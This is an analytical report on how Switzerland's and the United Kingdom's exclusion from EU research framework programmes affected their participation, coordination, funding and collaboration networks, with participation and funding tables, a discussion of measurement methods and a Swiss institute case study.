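# How exclusion from joint research funding programmes reshapes scientific collaboration networks

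## EU research programmes, association, and how collaboration is measured

The European Union (EU) funds much of its cross-border research through framework programmes, which are multi-year budgets that researchers in many countries compete for. Countries outside the EU can pay to join. Political disputes have shut such countries out, wholly or in part, three times: Switzerland from 2014 to 2016 and again from 2021 to 2024, and the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2023. Both have since returned. Their cases bear on what happens to scientists' links abroad when politics removes their country from a shared funding programme.

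Money is only part of what researchers lose through exclusion, since the Swiss and UK governments replaced much of the EU funding. Scientists interviewed for Physics Today's *Switzerland and the UK are relegated to sidelines of European research framework* (2022) valued the collaborations and competition that come with the grants more than the grants themselves. A framework programme gives researchers in different countries a reason to form a team, a deadline for doing so and a common set of rules.

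The EU has run research programmes since 1984. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe, with a budget of €93.5 billion after a cut in 2024, covers 2021 to 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs Horizon Europe. According to its *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), 81% of the grant money awarded by January 2025 went to collaborative projects. Most of these projects belong to Pillar II, which funds large joint work on subjects such as health, climate and digital technology and received 59% of the funding. Pillar I received 26%. It includes the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers on scientific merit, and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA), which pay for researchers to train or work in another country.

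### From first phone call to first paper

Suppose a group at a Dutch university wants to build a drought-warning system for farms. It needs soil records from Spain, a company to make sensors, and help with satellite images from a laboratory in Switzerland. The group first looks for a call, a published invitation to bid on a set topic. According to the UK Research Office (UKRO) factsheet *UK Participation in EU Programmes for Research, Innovation, Earth Observation* (2025), the 2025 calls on food, farming and environment opened on 6 May and single-stage bids were due between 16 and 24 September, which gave bidders about nineteen weeks. Some calls have two stages, with a short outline due in September and a full proposal the following February.

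In those weeks the Dutch group must assemble a consortium, the set of organisations that applies together and then does the work. The average Pillar II consortium has 16 partners, compared with 12 in Horizon 2020. Few people could recruit fifteen strangers in four months, so it makes sense to start with colleagues from earlier projects, before the call opens. Past collaborations therefore lead to new ones, and a laboratory that misses one round is less well placed to join the next.

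After the deadline, independent experts score each proposal on excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of the planned work. For ERC grants, only excellence counts. The Horizon Europe Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) gives the Commission five months from the deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant. By January 2025, Pillar II grants were taking 244 days on average, almost exactly the eight months allowed.

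After the signature, the partners hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, collect data for a season or two, write, and wait for peer review. Fields differ a great deal, but for a project like this one it is reasonable to expect the first joint paper two years or more after signing. Projects commonly run for three years or longer.

### The coordinator and the doubtful partner

One member of the consortium, here the Dutch university, is the coordinator, which leads the bid and answers to the Commission for the project. When a bid asks for €500,000 or more, the coordinator is normally the only partner whose finances the Commission checks. Saric, Bolz and colleagues (2021), in *The consequences of compromising the EU’s free movement of persons principle*, a study of one Swiss health institute, point out that the coordinator's budget usually includes the money for managing the project,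 and that leading a project makes an institute visible to the Commission and to other researchers. The coordinator also has the largest say in what the project will study and who will join. Joël Mesot, president of the Swiss university ETH Zürich, told Physics Today that Swiss and British researchers had lost this influence, since they could not lead projects and partners did not have to invite them.

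A coordinator has strong reasons to be careful about whom to invite. Only 16.4% of eligible Horizon Europe proposals win a grant. Experts rated more than half of all proposals as high quality, but the budget could fund only 30% of those. Bids are also expensive to prepare, and 44% of applicants think the cost is out of proportion, according to a Commission finding reported by Science|Business, a research policy news service. After the grant is signed, if a partner with EU funding fails to do its share of the work, the Regulation obliges the others to do it without extra EU money unless the Commission releases them. A shared insurance fund covers unpaid debts to the EU but not unfinished research.

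The Swiss laboratory's status may be unclear in the week when the Dutch group settles its list of partners. If the laboratory turns out to be ineligible for EU money, it will have to find other funds or someone else will have to take over the satellite work, and signing may be delayed. An Austrian laboratory with nearly the same skills would avoid these problems. The coordinator can leave out the Swiss laboratory without a ruling from Brussels and without giving anyone a reason.

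By March 2022, a British official, Frances Wood, was telling a briefing that her staff across Europe kept hearing such fears, according to Science|Business' *How UK and Swiss researchers are coping without association to Horizon Europe* (2022). The fear can have its effect even if it is not well founded. Chemistry World's *Brexit led to decline in UK participation in EU research programmes* reports that Horizon 2020 bids with UK partners did not fail more often, although many researchers expected them to. Once a consortium has its grant, a partner left out at the start can seldom join later. "Once a network has crystallized, if you are out, you are out," the Lausanne physicist Jean-Philippe Brantut told Physics Today about quantum research.

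### What each status allows

Researchers in a member state are entitled to take part. They can lead projects and receive EU money, and they count towards the legal minimum for a consortium, which is three independent organisations from three different countries. At least one must come from a member state, and the other two from member states or associated countries.

An associated country is a non-EU country that pays into the programme under an agreement, and its researchers take part on nearly the same terms as those in member states. They can lead projects, receive EU funding and hold ERC grants at home. The Regulation gives the country no decision-making power, though the country may send observers to the committees. Its payment must also stay in line with the funding its researchers win, and is corrected automatically when the two differ widely. Some agreements cover only part of the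 programme. Canada, New Zealand and South Korea, for instance, have joined only Pillar II.

A country without such an agreement is non-associated. Its researchers may still join most collaborative projects, but they must bring their own money unless the country is poor or the Commission judges the partner essential. Normally they cannot lead a project, and their country does not count towards the minimum number of countries required. Science|Business pointed out that a team from Switzerland, Germany and Austria was therefore one country short in 2022. The minimum will seldom matter in a consortium of sixteen, so losing the right to lead and coordinators' doubts probably matter more. Researchers in non-associated countries also cannot hold ERC grants or MSCA fellowships at home. Confusingly, the Commission calls a partner that joins a project without EU money an "associated partner", although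 such partners typically come from non-associated countries.

Even associated countries can be excluded from some calls, because the Commission can reserve those that touch on security or strategic interests for member states and selected others. These calls were usually in quantum technology and space, but for 2025 the Commission added artificial intelligence, high-performance computing and telecommunications to the fields where it might restrict access. The UK then gained access to the vast majority of these calls. Switzerland gained access to the restricted calls in the 2026–2027 work programme, which cover artificial intelligence among other subjects, only on 12 December 2025, according to the *Status update* (2025) from SERI, the Swiss government's research secretariat.

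### Swiss and British status since 2014

Switzerland was not associated with EU research programmes until 2004, and stayed associated through 2013, according to SERI's *Participation of Switzerland in EU programmes and initiatives for research and innovation* (2025). The European Commission's *Swiss participation in Horizon 2020* (2017) sets out the terms from September 2014, and the Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2026) gives the date of every change since June 2021.

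| Country | Period | Status | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | January to 14 September 2014 | Undefined | No association agreement in force | Saric and colleagues |
| Switzerland | 15 September 2014 to 31 December 2016 | Partly associated | Associated for ERC, MSCA and the rest of the "Excellent Science" pillar, for measures to widen participation and for nuclear research; non-associated elsewhere | European Commission |
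| Switzerland | 2017 to 2020 | Associated | All of Horizon 2020 | European Commission |
| Switzerland | Calls of 2021 to 2024 | Non-associated | Most collaborative projects open, without EU money; ERC calls open again if launched after 18 March 2024 | European Commission |
| Switzerland | Calls of 2025 onwards | Associated | Transitional access from 1 January 2025; agreement signed on 10 November 2025, with effect back to 1 January | SERI |
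| United Kingdom | 2014 to 31 January 2020 | Member state | Full rights | – |
| United Kingdom | February to December 2020 | Outside the EU, still in Horizon 2020 | Access continued under the Withdrawal Agreement | UKRO |
| United Kingdom | Calls of 2021 to 2023 | Non-associated | Experts assessed UK bids as usual; no leading role, no place in the minimum, normally no EU money | UKRO |
| United Kingdom | Calls of 2024 onwards | Associated | Everything except the EIC Fund, which buys shares in young companies; provisional access to that fund from 2026 | European Commission |

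Switzerland and the UK regained access to EU funding under different rules, which affects the figures. In 2017 a Swiss partner's status depended on when the grant was signed, so a laboratory that had applied under the old terms in 2016 could receive EU money if the grant was signed in January 2017. For UK partners, it depended on the budget year. The European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (2024) rules out EU grants to UK organisations from budgets of 2023 or earlier, save in exceptional cases, even if the grant was signed later. British partners in those projects remain nationally funded until the projects end. EU funding data will therefore show the British return later and more gradually than collaboration data.

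### Four kinds of data

Proposals give the earliest sign of a change in collaboration because they record whom applicants chose to work with, and a change in those choices can appear within months of a deadline. The Commission counts an "application" each time an organisation takes part in a proposal, so one bid by sixteen partners counts as sixteen applications. About 20% of applications succeed, compared with 16.4% of proposals, which implies that winning bids have more partners on average than losing ones. Proposal data do not include laboratories that nobody invited, so an analyst can detect their absence only as a shortfall against some expected number.

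Grants follow about eight months after the deadline. They show which teams will work together, who leads and how much the EU pays. However, they reflect both the partners' willingness to team up and the experts' assessment, so a country can lose grants while its researchers receive as many invitations as before. Grant counts can also use different units. Evroux (2026), in *Research and innovation*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, counts 5,970 UK "projects" in Horizon Europe by 9 January 2026, which correspond to 3,659 grant agreements. The larger number counts participations, one for each organisation in each project. Comparing it with another country's grant agreements would inflate the British figure by more than 60%.

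The data sources also change when the UK's status does. Universities UK (2026), the association of British universities, took its figures for 2021 to 2023 from the national funder UKRI, and those for the Horizon 2020 programme and for 2024 from the Commission. A jump in the figures between Horizon 2020 and 2021, or between 2023 and 2024, could therefore come from the change of source. Universities UK's *Annexe 1* (2026) adds that the Commission updates its data continuously, so repeating a query may give a slightly different answer. The Commission's interim evaluation treats the UK as associated from 2021, although it became associated only in 2024, so the evaluation's totals for "associated countries" include British partners from the years of exclusion.

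Researchers' moves are the hardest to follow. By January 2025 the Commission had recorded 8,307 researchers with MSCA mobility grants and 1,662 with ERC grants. These counts cover only people who moved with EU money, not those who took ordinary jobs abroad. Those other moves can be traced through the addresses that authors give on successive papers, but only once the papers are published.

Joint papers are the last measure to appear. They record research that people finished together, whoever funded it, so they come closest to what most people mean by collaboration. By the end of March 2017, three years and three months into Horizon 2020, grant holders had reported 2,827 validated peer-reviewed papers. The total had reached about 245,000 by December 2024, and 43% of those papers were reported in 2021 or later, after the programme had ended. The two totals are not strictly comparable because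 the Commission changed how it verified papers in between. They also make the delay look longer than it is, since grant holders tend to report papers when a project closes, some time after publication, but the actual delay is still years long.

Two measures of joint papers are in common use. Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024*, defines the collaboration rate as a country's internationally co-authored papers divided by all its papers. Suppose Austria publishes 10,000 papers in a year and 800 have a Swiss co-author. The share is 8%. If 6,000 of the Austrian papers are international and an analyst divides by those instead, it is 13%. The second measure is collaboration intensity, which allows for the size of the partner. In outline it is

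intensity = (joint papers ÷ Austria's papers) ÷ (Switzerland's papers ÷ all papers in the network).

If Switzerland contributes to 4% of all papers, the intensity is 8% ÷ 4% = 2, or twice as many joint papers as expected by chance. A value of 1 means that the two countries write together as often as their sizes predict. When a partner grows quickly, the share can rise while the intensity falls.

Databases of papers are least reliable for the most recent years. Hladchenko used OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, in which about 30% of authors each year have incomplete affiliations, a share that has risen substantially in recent years. She dealt with this by keeping only papers with at least one citation, which leaves even fewer of the newest papers. An apparent fall in joint papers in the last year or two of any such series may therefore not be real.

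In the drought project, these delays add up to several years. If the Dutch group drops the Swiss laboratory in the summer of 2021 and submits in October, the laboratory is missing from the proposal data that autumn and from the grant data by June 2022. Work starts in autumn 2022. The first papers, without a Swiss author, come out in 2024 or 2025 and are usable in an index perhaps a year later. Meanwhile, the laboratory may still be publishing with Dutch colleagues from a Horizon 2020 project that ended in 2022, which would keep up its number of joint papers. A country shut out in 2021 and readmitted in 2024 could therefore have its lowest co-publication figures after its return.

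### What would have happened anyway

A country's participation count can fall for reasons other than exclusion, and it can hold steady even when exclusion did harm. When the average consortium grew from 12 partners to 16, each project had a third more places, and a country that lost nothing should have gained some of them. The pandemic, a change of subjects in the calls or a national funding squeeze can also affect the count. Researchers can account for such changes with a control group of countries that went through them without being excluded. If a country's participations fall by 20% while those of the control group rise by 10%, comparing 80 with 110 gives a better estimate of the loss, about 27%.

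Countries that closely resemble Switzerland or the UK are hard to find, so a synthetic control combines several into a weighted average. An analyst might find that an average of 50% Austria, 30% Denmark and 20% Norway closely matched the Swiss figures for the ten years before the exclusion. The analyst then applies the same weights to the years after it and treats the gap between this average and the actual Swiss figures as the effect. To check the result, the analyst can repeat the procedure for countries that were not excluded. If it produces gaps of similar size, the Swiss gap may be noise. The method needs a long, stable period before the exclusion, and its estimate is wrong if the country was already falling behind because researchers expected disruption.

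A further problem arises when the control countries belong to the same programme. In the example, the Dutch group replaced its Swiss partner with an Austrian one, so Switzerland lost a place and Austria gained it. A comparison between Switzerland and Austria counts that single replacement twice. The error is small if the lost places are spread over thirty countries, but larger if they go to the few countries most like Switzerland, which are the ones an analyst would choose for the mixture.

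## Switzerland 2014–2016: partial exclusion and return

On 9 February 2014, Swiss voters narrowly accepted a popular initiative "against mass immigration", which demanded quotas on immigrants, including those from the EU. A week later Switzerland refused to sign a protocol extending the free movement of people to Croatia, the EU's newest member. In response, the Commission suspended talks on research and education. It could do so easily because Horizon 2020 had started less than six weeks before the vote and the new research agreement was not yet in place. The research agreement belongs to a package of seven that Switzerland and the EU signed in 1999. According to SERI's *Swiss Participation in the European Union's research and innovation programmes and initiatives* (2023), it is the only one of the seven that they must renew for each framework programme.

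Swiss institutions immediately lost access to individual grants, including the ERC's 2014 Starting and Consolidator Grants, which go to researchers in the first twelve years after the doctorate, and the MSCA's Global Fellowships. In March 2014 the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's largest public source of research money, set up competitions to replace the ERC grants. The replacement grants funded the research but carried less prestige. "They were not so shiny on your CV," Roland Siegwart, a robotics professor at ETH Zürich, recalled in Science|Business' *Switzerland's exile from EU research is a cautionary tale for the UK* (2017).

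Switzerland and the EU signed a partial association agreement on 5 December 2014 and backdated it to 15 September. It covered about a third of Horizon 2020, including the ERC, so a Swiss laboratory's status now depended on the call. *Switzerland's participation in H2020 and source of funding* (2019), a table from EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, divides the programme into three categories: no Swiss participation, participation as an associated country with Commission funding, and participation as a "third country" (the EU's term for a non-associated country) with SERI funding. Three schemes for companies remained closed to Swiss participants until 2017.

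Switzerland would automatically gain full association in 2017 if it kept free movement and extended it to Croatia. In December 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a compromise law that avoided outright quotas, and the government ratified the Croatia protocol on 16 December. Switzerland rejoined the whole programme on 1 January 2017.

### How far the Swiss share fell

SERI published its first count in January 2016, using data up to July 2015. *Facts and figures on Swiss participation in European framework programmes for research* (2016) lists 318 Swiss participations and 15 Swiss-coordinated projects in the first eighteen months of Horizon 2020. A 2018 report by SERI (SEFRI in French), *La participation de la Suisse aux programmes-cadres européens de recherche*, compares these figures with newer ones and with those for the previous programme, FP7 (2007–2013). The table's first three columns of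 figures come from the 2018 report. The last column shows the March 2018 totals minus the July 2015 totals, and is approximate because SERI rounded its percentages.

| Swiss share of | FP7 | Horizon 2020 to July 2015 | Horizon 2020 to March 2018 | Added between July 2015 and March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participations | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.4% | about 2.6% |
| Coordinations | 3.9% (7th place) | 0.3% (24th place) | 2.6% (10th place) | about 3.6% |
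| Funding, including Swiss government money | 4.3% | 2.2% | 3.5% | about 4% |

Swiss officials and journalists quote the fall in coordinations from 3.9% to 0.3% more than any other figure, but the 0.3% reflects the confusion in 2014 much more than the partial association that followed. Because of the lag between deadline and grant, nearly all the projects in the July 2015 count came from bids submitted before December 2014. Their consortia had formed before the two sides signed the partial association agreement, many of them while Switzerland had no defined status.

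SEFRI also counts the holder of an individual ERC or MSCA grant as a coordinator. By March 2018 Switzerland had 210 ERC grants, equal to about half of its 422 coordinations. Part of the collapse in coordinations therefore came from the two ERC calls Switzerland missed, and part of the rebound came from researchers regaining access to grants that require no partners abroad. Participations, most of which depend on an invitation or a joint bid, recovered less. Even after July 2015 the Swiss share was only about four fifths of its FP7 level.

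### Year by year

SEFRI's yearly figures, which count projects by start year, allow a comparison with the previous change of programme in 2007, when Switzerland was fully associated.

| Year of project start | New participations | New coordinations | Funding (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 571 | 67 | 242 |
| 2007 (FP7 begins) | 210 | 42 | 89 |
| 2008 | 605 | 85 | 325 |
| 2013 | 761 | 164 | 448 |
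| 2014 (Horizon 2020 begins) | 326 | 135 | 254 |
| 2015 | 506 | 53 | 275 |
| 2016 | 637 | 153 | 426 |
| 2017 (about 95% complete) | 619 | 182 | 385 |

The sharp drop in participations in 2014 is poor evidence of harm. Because of the same lag, few participations begin in the first year of any programme, and the drop in 2007 was even steeper. Of the 326 participations that began in 2014, 311 still belonged to FP7.

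The damage was visible in 2015, the second year of Horizon 2020, when Swiss participations were 34% below their level before the change of programme. In the second year of FP7, they had been 6% above their level before that programme began. The EU's annual budget for the programmes grew by similar amounts over the two periods, 6% and 8%, so budget growth cannot explain the difference. New Swiss coordinations in 2015 were down by two thirds from 2013. In 2016, with Switzerland still only partly associated, they nearly returned to their 2013 level, while participations reached 84% of theirs and funding 95%.

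SEFRI also compares Switzerland with Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, using an index that divides a country's share of programme money by its share of European GDP, with 100 meaning that the two shares are equal. Switzerland averaged about 200 over ten years and ranked in the top three until 2012, but by 2015 it had dropped to 120 and last place. The other four countries went through the same change of programme, which makes the exclusion a likely cause. However, Switzerland's position had been slipping since 2012, before the vote, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

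EU funding stayed low for longer than total funding, which recovers by 2016 in the table above because it includes Swiss government payments. Martins (2022), in *European research excellence in times of non-association*, an analysis for the SNSF, found a sharp decline in EU contributions to Swiss institutions between 2014 and 2017. In the first eighteen months, the Swiss government supplied 81.5% of the CHF 172 million awarded to Swiss participants, leaving about CHF 32 million from the EU. Switzerland still funded some projects that started in 2017 because their contracts dated from 2016.

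SERI's final count for Horizon 2020 is 4,967 Swiss participations and CHF 3.04 billion in funding, up 13% and 22% from 4,382 and CHF 2.50 billion in FP7. The programme's budget had grown by about half, though, so Switzerland's share fell. This comparison slightly understates Swiss growth, because the franc had strengthened against the euro and the same grant was worth fewer francs. In 2018 SERI had forecast CHF 3.21 billion if Switzerland kept its 3.5% share, and CHF 3.95 billion if it matched its FP7 share over the whole programme. The result was below both, but SERI had applied those shares to a budget that included construction money for the ITER fusion reactor, so its forecasts were probably too high.

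Annual Swiss funding after the return was stronger than the programme total suggests. Swiss institutions won CHF 394 million in 2017 and CHF 502 million in 2019, compared with CHF 381 million in 2012. Coordinations and individual grants also made up a larger share of Swiss participations across Horizon 2020 than in FP7. In absolute terms, annual funding had therefore recovered by 2019 at the latest, but Switzerland did not regain the work it had missed in the first two years.

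### Paying Swiss partners from Bern

In June 2014 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to pay for Swiss project partners whom the Commission would not fund. It had done the same from 1992 until Switzerland's first association in 2004. A Swiss laboratory joined a consortium and wrote its part of the proposal as before. Independent experts in Brussels assessed the whole bid, including the Swiss work. If the bid won, the EU funded the other partners, and SERI signed a separate contract with the Swiss partner and paid it in three instalments over the project. The consortium left the Swiss partner's costs out of the budget it requested from the EU.

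By March 2018 SERI had committed CHF 478 million in this way, 42% of all the money awarded to Swiss participants in Horizon 2020 up to then. The Swiss Federal Audit Office reported an estimate that the scheme would fund about 1,000 projects with almost CHF 600 million, and that payments and supervision would continue until around 2024, years after the exclusion ended.

Money was not the limiting factor. In 2013 the government had budgeted CHF 4.06 billion for full association to Horizon 2020 and the related nuclear programmes, but by 2018 it expected to spend about CHF 800 million less. The saving came partly from the smaller contribution that Switzerland owed the EU as a partial member and partly from a weaker euro. SEFRI also attributes part of it to the small number of Swiss partners in the projects that the government would have funded, though it could not put a figure on each cause.

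Saric and colleagues write that the Swiss government's funding for applicants was largely unknown outside Switzerland. But Nicole Wyss, who advised Swiss applicants at the Euresearch office in Bern, told Science|Business that "things settled down a lot" after the government promised to cover all applicants, and that researchers abroad were willing to include Swiss scientists again. Participations rose in both 2015 and 2016, which fits her account fairly well. However, the promise may not have been the only cause, because partial association followed only a few months later.

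### Closed calls, unclear rules and cautious partners

A country's numbers can fall because the rules exclude its researchers or because partners who could have worked with them chose not to. The Swiss figures allow these two causes to be roughly separated, at least for participations. If Switzerland had kept its FP7 share, it would have had about 2,580 participations by March 2018. It had 1,942, about 630 fewer.

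The calls closed to Swiss organisations explain only a small part of the shortfall. Andreas Mortensen, EPFL's vice-president for research, estimated that his institute had lost as many as eight ERC grants. EPFL held a little under a quarter of Swiss coordinations, so Switzerland may have lost around 35. Horizon 2020's programme for innovation in small firms was closed to the Swiss until 2017, and by March 2018 they had 6 of its 1,585 participations. Their FP7 share would have given them about 50. Together, these losses come to about 80 participations, an eighth of the shortfall. The estimates are crude and may omit grants to small firms from other parts of the budget. Even if the true number were twice as high, three quarters of the shortfall would still be in calls that Swiss organisations could enter with funding from their own government.

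Some of the remainder may reflect the decline that had already begun in 2012. Much of it was probably caution, both abroad and in Switzerland. SEFRI, which was in regular contact with researchers, reports that some consortia expressly excluded colleagues based in Switzerland and that existing networks did not invite them again. It also thinks Swiss institutions may have given up on some projects.

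It is harder to tell whether rules or caution kept Swiss researchers from leading projects. Saric and colleagues state that Swiss applicants could not coordinate projects in the parts of the programme where they had third-country status, which would be enough to explain the lack of Swiss coordinators there until the end of 2016. In the spring of 2014, however, researchers did not know whether third countries could coordinate, so many consortia that had planned on a Swiss coordinator gave the job to another partner at the last minute, according to SEFRI. Official accounts of the older practice also conflict. SEFRI wrote in 2018 that Swiss researchers could lead projects only after the association of 2004, but according to SERI's 2023 report, non-associated countries led projects before then.

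SEFRI's 2018 counts combine consortium leaders with holders of individual grants, so they do not show how many coordinations were lost because of the missed ERC calls and how many because consortia changed their leader. SERI's 2023 report separates the two groups, but only in totals for the whole of Horizon 2020. The headline figure therefore does not establish that a ban on leading consortia cut the Swiss share to a tenth of its former level.

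Weaker science is unlikely to explain the fall in Swiss participation. According to SERI's *Facts and figures on Switzerland's participation in the European Framework Programmes* (2018), proposals with a Swiss participant had a 15.9% success rate under Horizon 2020, compared with an average of 13.6%. The gap was proportionally similar in FP7, at 24.1% against 21.2%. However, the high success rate does not show that Swiss researchers were unharmed. SERI suspects that those who kept applying were the strongest and most experienced, or had EU partners who stood by them.

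### The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute

Saric and colleagues studied the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute (Swiss TPH) in Basel, which has about 800 staff and works mostly in low- and middle-income countries. In 2013 its directors decided that it should start leading EU consortia, which it had normally joined as an ordinary partner. From 2013 to 2017 it led none. The researchers, who work in the institute's grants office, regard this delay of several years as a direct result of the political dispute. Their explanation is reasonable, but only about one proposal in seven succeeded, so an institute new to leading consortia might have won nothing for a few years anyway.

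Saric and colleagues do not name any project that the institute lost, and they could not have found most of them, because a laboratory seldom hears about a bid it was not invited to join. They surveyed the Swiss TPH applicants behind 51 Horizon 2020 bids in 2019 and received 32 replies. Four respondents said that collaborators had rejected or excluded them because of Switzerland's status. Some had learned only afterwards that former partners had submitted a bid without them. Three had to decline invitations to join bids to a European programme for clinical trials on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis because they were not eligible.

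The institute's income shows no such losses. Its EU grants averaged CHF 2.2 million a year between 2007 and 2019. They were below that average in 2014, 2015 and 2017, but also in four of the years before the vote. They were exceptionally high in 2016 because the institute joined one very large project. With so few grants, a single success can hide several lost invitations. The institute gets only 3–5% of its budget from the EU, and its total research funding stayed between CHF 23.7 million and CHF 27.1 million a year from 2014 to 2019.

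Swiss TPH adapted mainly through its grants office. Its staff kept in touch with SERI and the Commission, explained the changing rules to partners abroad, and handled budget forms and legal statements that researchers would otherwise have had to complete. The institute also favoured long-standing partners over new ones, and could draw on income from teaching, services and funders outside Europe. A university department that depended on ERC grants would have had much less other income to draw on.

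Some foreign partners thought that a Swiss team's costs would push the consortium over the budget limit recommended by the EU. Others, according to three respondents, saw a Swiss team as an advantage because the money it brought added to the budget. Consortia sometimes looked for an extra partner from a country with full status, which made them larger and left the Swiss team with a peripheral role.

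In 2014 the institute's project leaders reported that partners were cutting ties, that invitations were becoming rarer and that an anti-Swiss attitude was growing in European research. In 2019, 94% of respondents thought that their collaborators' willingness or ability to work with them had not suffered. The institute's success rate with EU proposals, which had been falling since 2007, rose again after 2017. Saric and colleagues suggest that the complaints of 2014 may have reflected worry more than experience, or that memories had faded by 2019. They also credit their own office, and admit that this could bias them. Their survey of partners abroad adds little, since only six of 37 replied, all six had bid with the institute, and the survey left out researchers who had stopped working with it.

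### An exclusion with a floor under it

This exclusion was milder than its name suggests because the ERC, the MSCA and the rest of Pillar I were open to Swiss institutions on full terms after September 2014. Swiss institutions have always been strong in Pillar I, which supplied about half of their Horizon 2020 money up to March 2018, compared with 35% for all countries. The figures therefore cannot show how losing individual grants for several years affects a country, including its ability to recruit. Even so, Mortensen said that hiring foreign talent had become harder.

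The partial exclusion was also short compared with the length of a project. About 350 Swiss participations in FP7 began in 2014 and 2015, and the Swiss teams in those projects went on working with EU partners for years with EU funding. Most of these teams would still have been in regular contact with their partners when full access returned in 2017, whereas a longer exclusion would have outlasted the projects. The agreement of December 2014 also named 2017 as the year of return if Switzerland met the conditions, and researchers who expect a partner back in two years have less reason to replace them permanently.

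Three years may have been too short for lasting damage to appear, or grant counts may not capture the damage. At the end of 2017, Mortensen expected the damage to take at least five years to disappear. Nobody could test this because Switzerland lost its association again in 2021.

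## United Kingdom 2016–2020: decline while still fully eligible

In Switzerland, closed calls and cautious partners reduced participation at the same time, so their effects can be separated only roughly. The effect of partners' caution is easier to isolate in the British case because no calls closed to British organisations before 2021. UK voters chose to leave the EU on 23 June 2016, the government gave formal notice in March 2017, and the country left on 31 January 2020. British organisations could still bid for Horizon 2020 grants, lead projects and receive EU money until the end of 2020, but their share of the places in bids halved.

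The fullest account of the decline is *Evaluation of UK participation in H2020* (2025), which the consultancy Technopolis carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry responsible for research. Technopolis analysed the Commission's records of proposals and grants from all countries, surveyed British applicants, and interviewed 14 people from government, funding bodies and academies.

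### A third fewer places in bids

In 2014 British organisations accounted for 12% of all participations in proposals, more than any other country. By 2020 their share had fallen to 6%, and the UK ranked fifth. The table compares the UK with the five countries that ranked next in 2014.

| Participations in Horizon 2020 proposals | 2014 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 15,607 | 10,600 | −32% |
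| Germany | 14,722 | 16,868 | +15% |
| Italy | 13,614 | 18,268 | +34% |
| Spain | 13,440 | 18,808 | +40% |
| France | 9,643 | 12,342 | +28% |
| Netherlands | 7,296 | 8,686 | +19% |

Together, the other five countries had 28% more participations in 2020 than in 2014. If the UK had grown at the same rate, it would have had about 19,900, and its actual figure was 47% lower. This percentage overstates the loss, because some of the places that British teams lost went to teams in these five countries. If all other countries gained proportionally from the six percentage points that the UK lost, this would account for about 7% growth in each, and the British shortfall would be about 43%. It would be smaller still if coordinators replaced British partners mainly with German, Italian or Spanish ones.

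Switzerland ranked ninth in 2020 with 4,947 participations. In 2014 it was outside the top ten, where the tenth country had 3,162, so Swiss participations grew by at least 56%, twice as fast as those of the five large countries. This growth is overstated because Swiss researchers had no defined status for months in 2014. Even so, Swiss teams were clearly rejoining consortia while British teams were dropping out.

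The ministry published the appendices separately, as the UK government's *Evaluation of UK Participation in H2020* (2025). They include the amount of EU money that British applicants requested each year.

| Year of bid | EU money requested by UK applicants (€ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.28 | – |
| 2015 | 9.82 | +6% |
| 2016 | 9.10 | −7% |
| 2017 | 7.65 | −16% |
| 2018 | 7.17 | −6% |
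| 2019 | 6.63 | −8% |
| 2020 | 6.13 | −8% |

The amount of money UK applicants requested fell most in 2017, the first full year after the vote, and kept falling by 6–8% a year until the programme ended. Because applicants elsewhere were requesting more, the UK's share of all money requested fell from 14% in 2016 to 7% in 2020. The UK amount had already fallen slightly in 2016, when some deadlines came before the vote, so a small part of the decline may have had other causes.

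The number of British organisations that joined at least one bid in a year fell from 3,642 in 2014 to 2,415 in 2020. Those still bidding took part in about 4.4 bids each, compared with 4.3 in 2014. The organisations that dropped out were probably occasional bidders, whose departure should have raised the average by more than this, so regular bidders must have cut back too. Participations fell by half among public bodies, by 39% among both small firms and research institutes, by 31% among universities and by 21% among larger companies.

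Grants fell after bids did. The number of projects with a British participant peaked in 2016, when most new grants still came from bids submitted before the vote, and was 35% lower in 2020. The number of British-led projects fell by 47.4% over the same four years. DSIT's highest figure for the fall in EU funding is 51.2%, but it also gives 35% and does not explain the difference.

Scientists for EU, a group that campaigned against Brexit, estimated in June 2021 that UK researchers had lost almost £1.5 billion (roughly €1.7 billion at the exchange rates of the time) from Horizon 2020 since the vote, according to Research Professional News' *Study examines cost to sector five years after the Brexit vote*. The ministry's figures make this plausible. Over the whole programme, British applicants won about 14% of the money they requested. If they had kept requesting as much each year as they did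 on average from 2014 to 2016, and won at the same rate, they would have received about €1.4 billion more by 2020. If they had kept their 2016 share of the growing total, the gain would have been about €2.1 billion.

### Fear of a British partner

In June 2025 the consultants asked British applicants what had changed after the referendum. Among those who had won at least one grant, 47% said their ability to join or form consortia had fallen significantly, and 55% said the same of their ability to coordinate a bid. Only 20% reported a significant drop in their interest in applying. British researchers' reluctance therefore seems to have mattered less than that of their partners abroad.

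The survey is weak evidence of how common these experiences were. It took place nine years after the vote, and only 11% of the grant winners whom the consultants contacted directly replied. Most of the other replies from grant winners came from people on the list of unsuccessful applicants who had in fact won something. Of the remaining unsuccessful applicants, 6% replied. People with a bad experience to report were probably more likely to reply. The respondents' accounts do fit the proposal data, which do not depend on memory.

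Respondents wrote that partners saw British members as a risk. "European partners stopped contacting us about potential proposals," one reported. Some believed that the rules now barred British organisations from leading bids, although the Commission maintained that nothing had changed. Interviewees described "anticipatory self-regulation", in which consortia left out British partners because they expected assessors to mark their bids down.

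Such fears were reasonable at the time, even though the UK received EU funding for the whole of Horizon 2020. A coordinator preparing a bid in early 2018 was planning a project that would start that winter and run until 2021 or 2022. The UK was due to leave in March 2019, and no agreement yet settled what would happen to its researchers afterwards. The rules had not changed by the bid deadline, but nobody could know what they would be in the project's third year. If the British partner lost its funding halfway through, the others might have to do its work without extra EU money.

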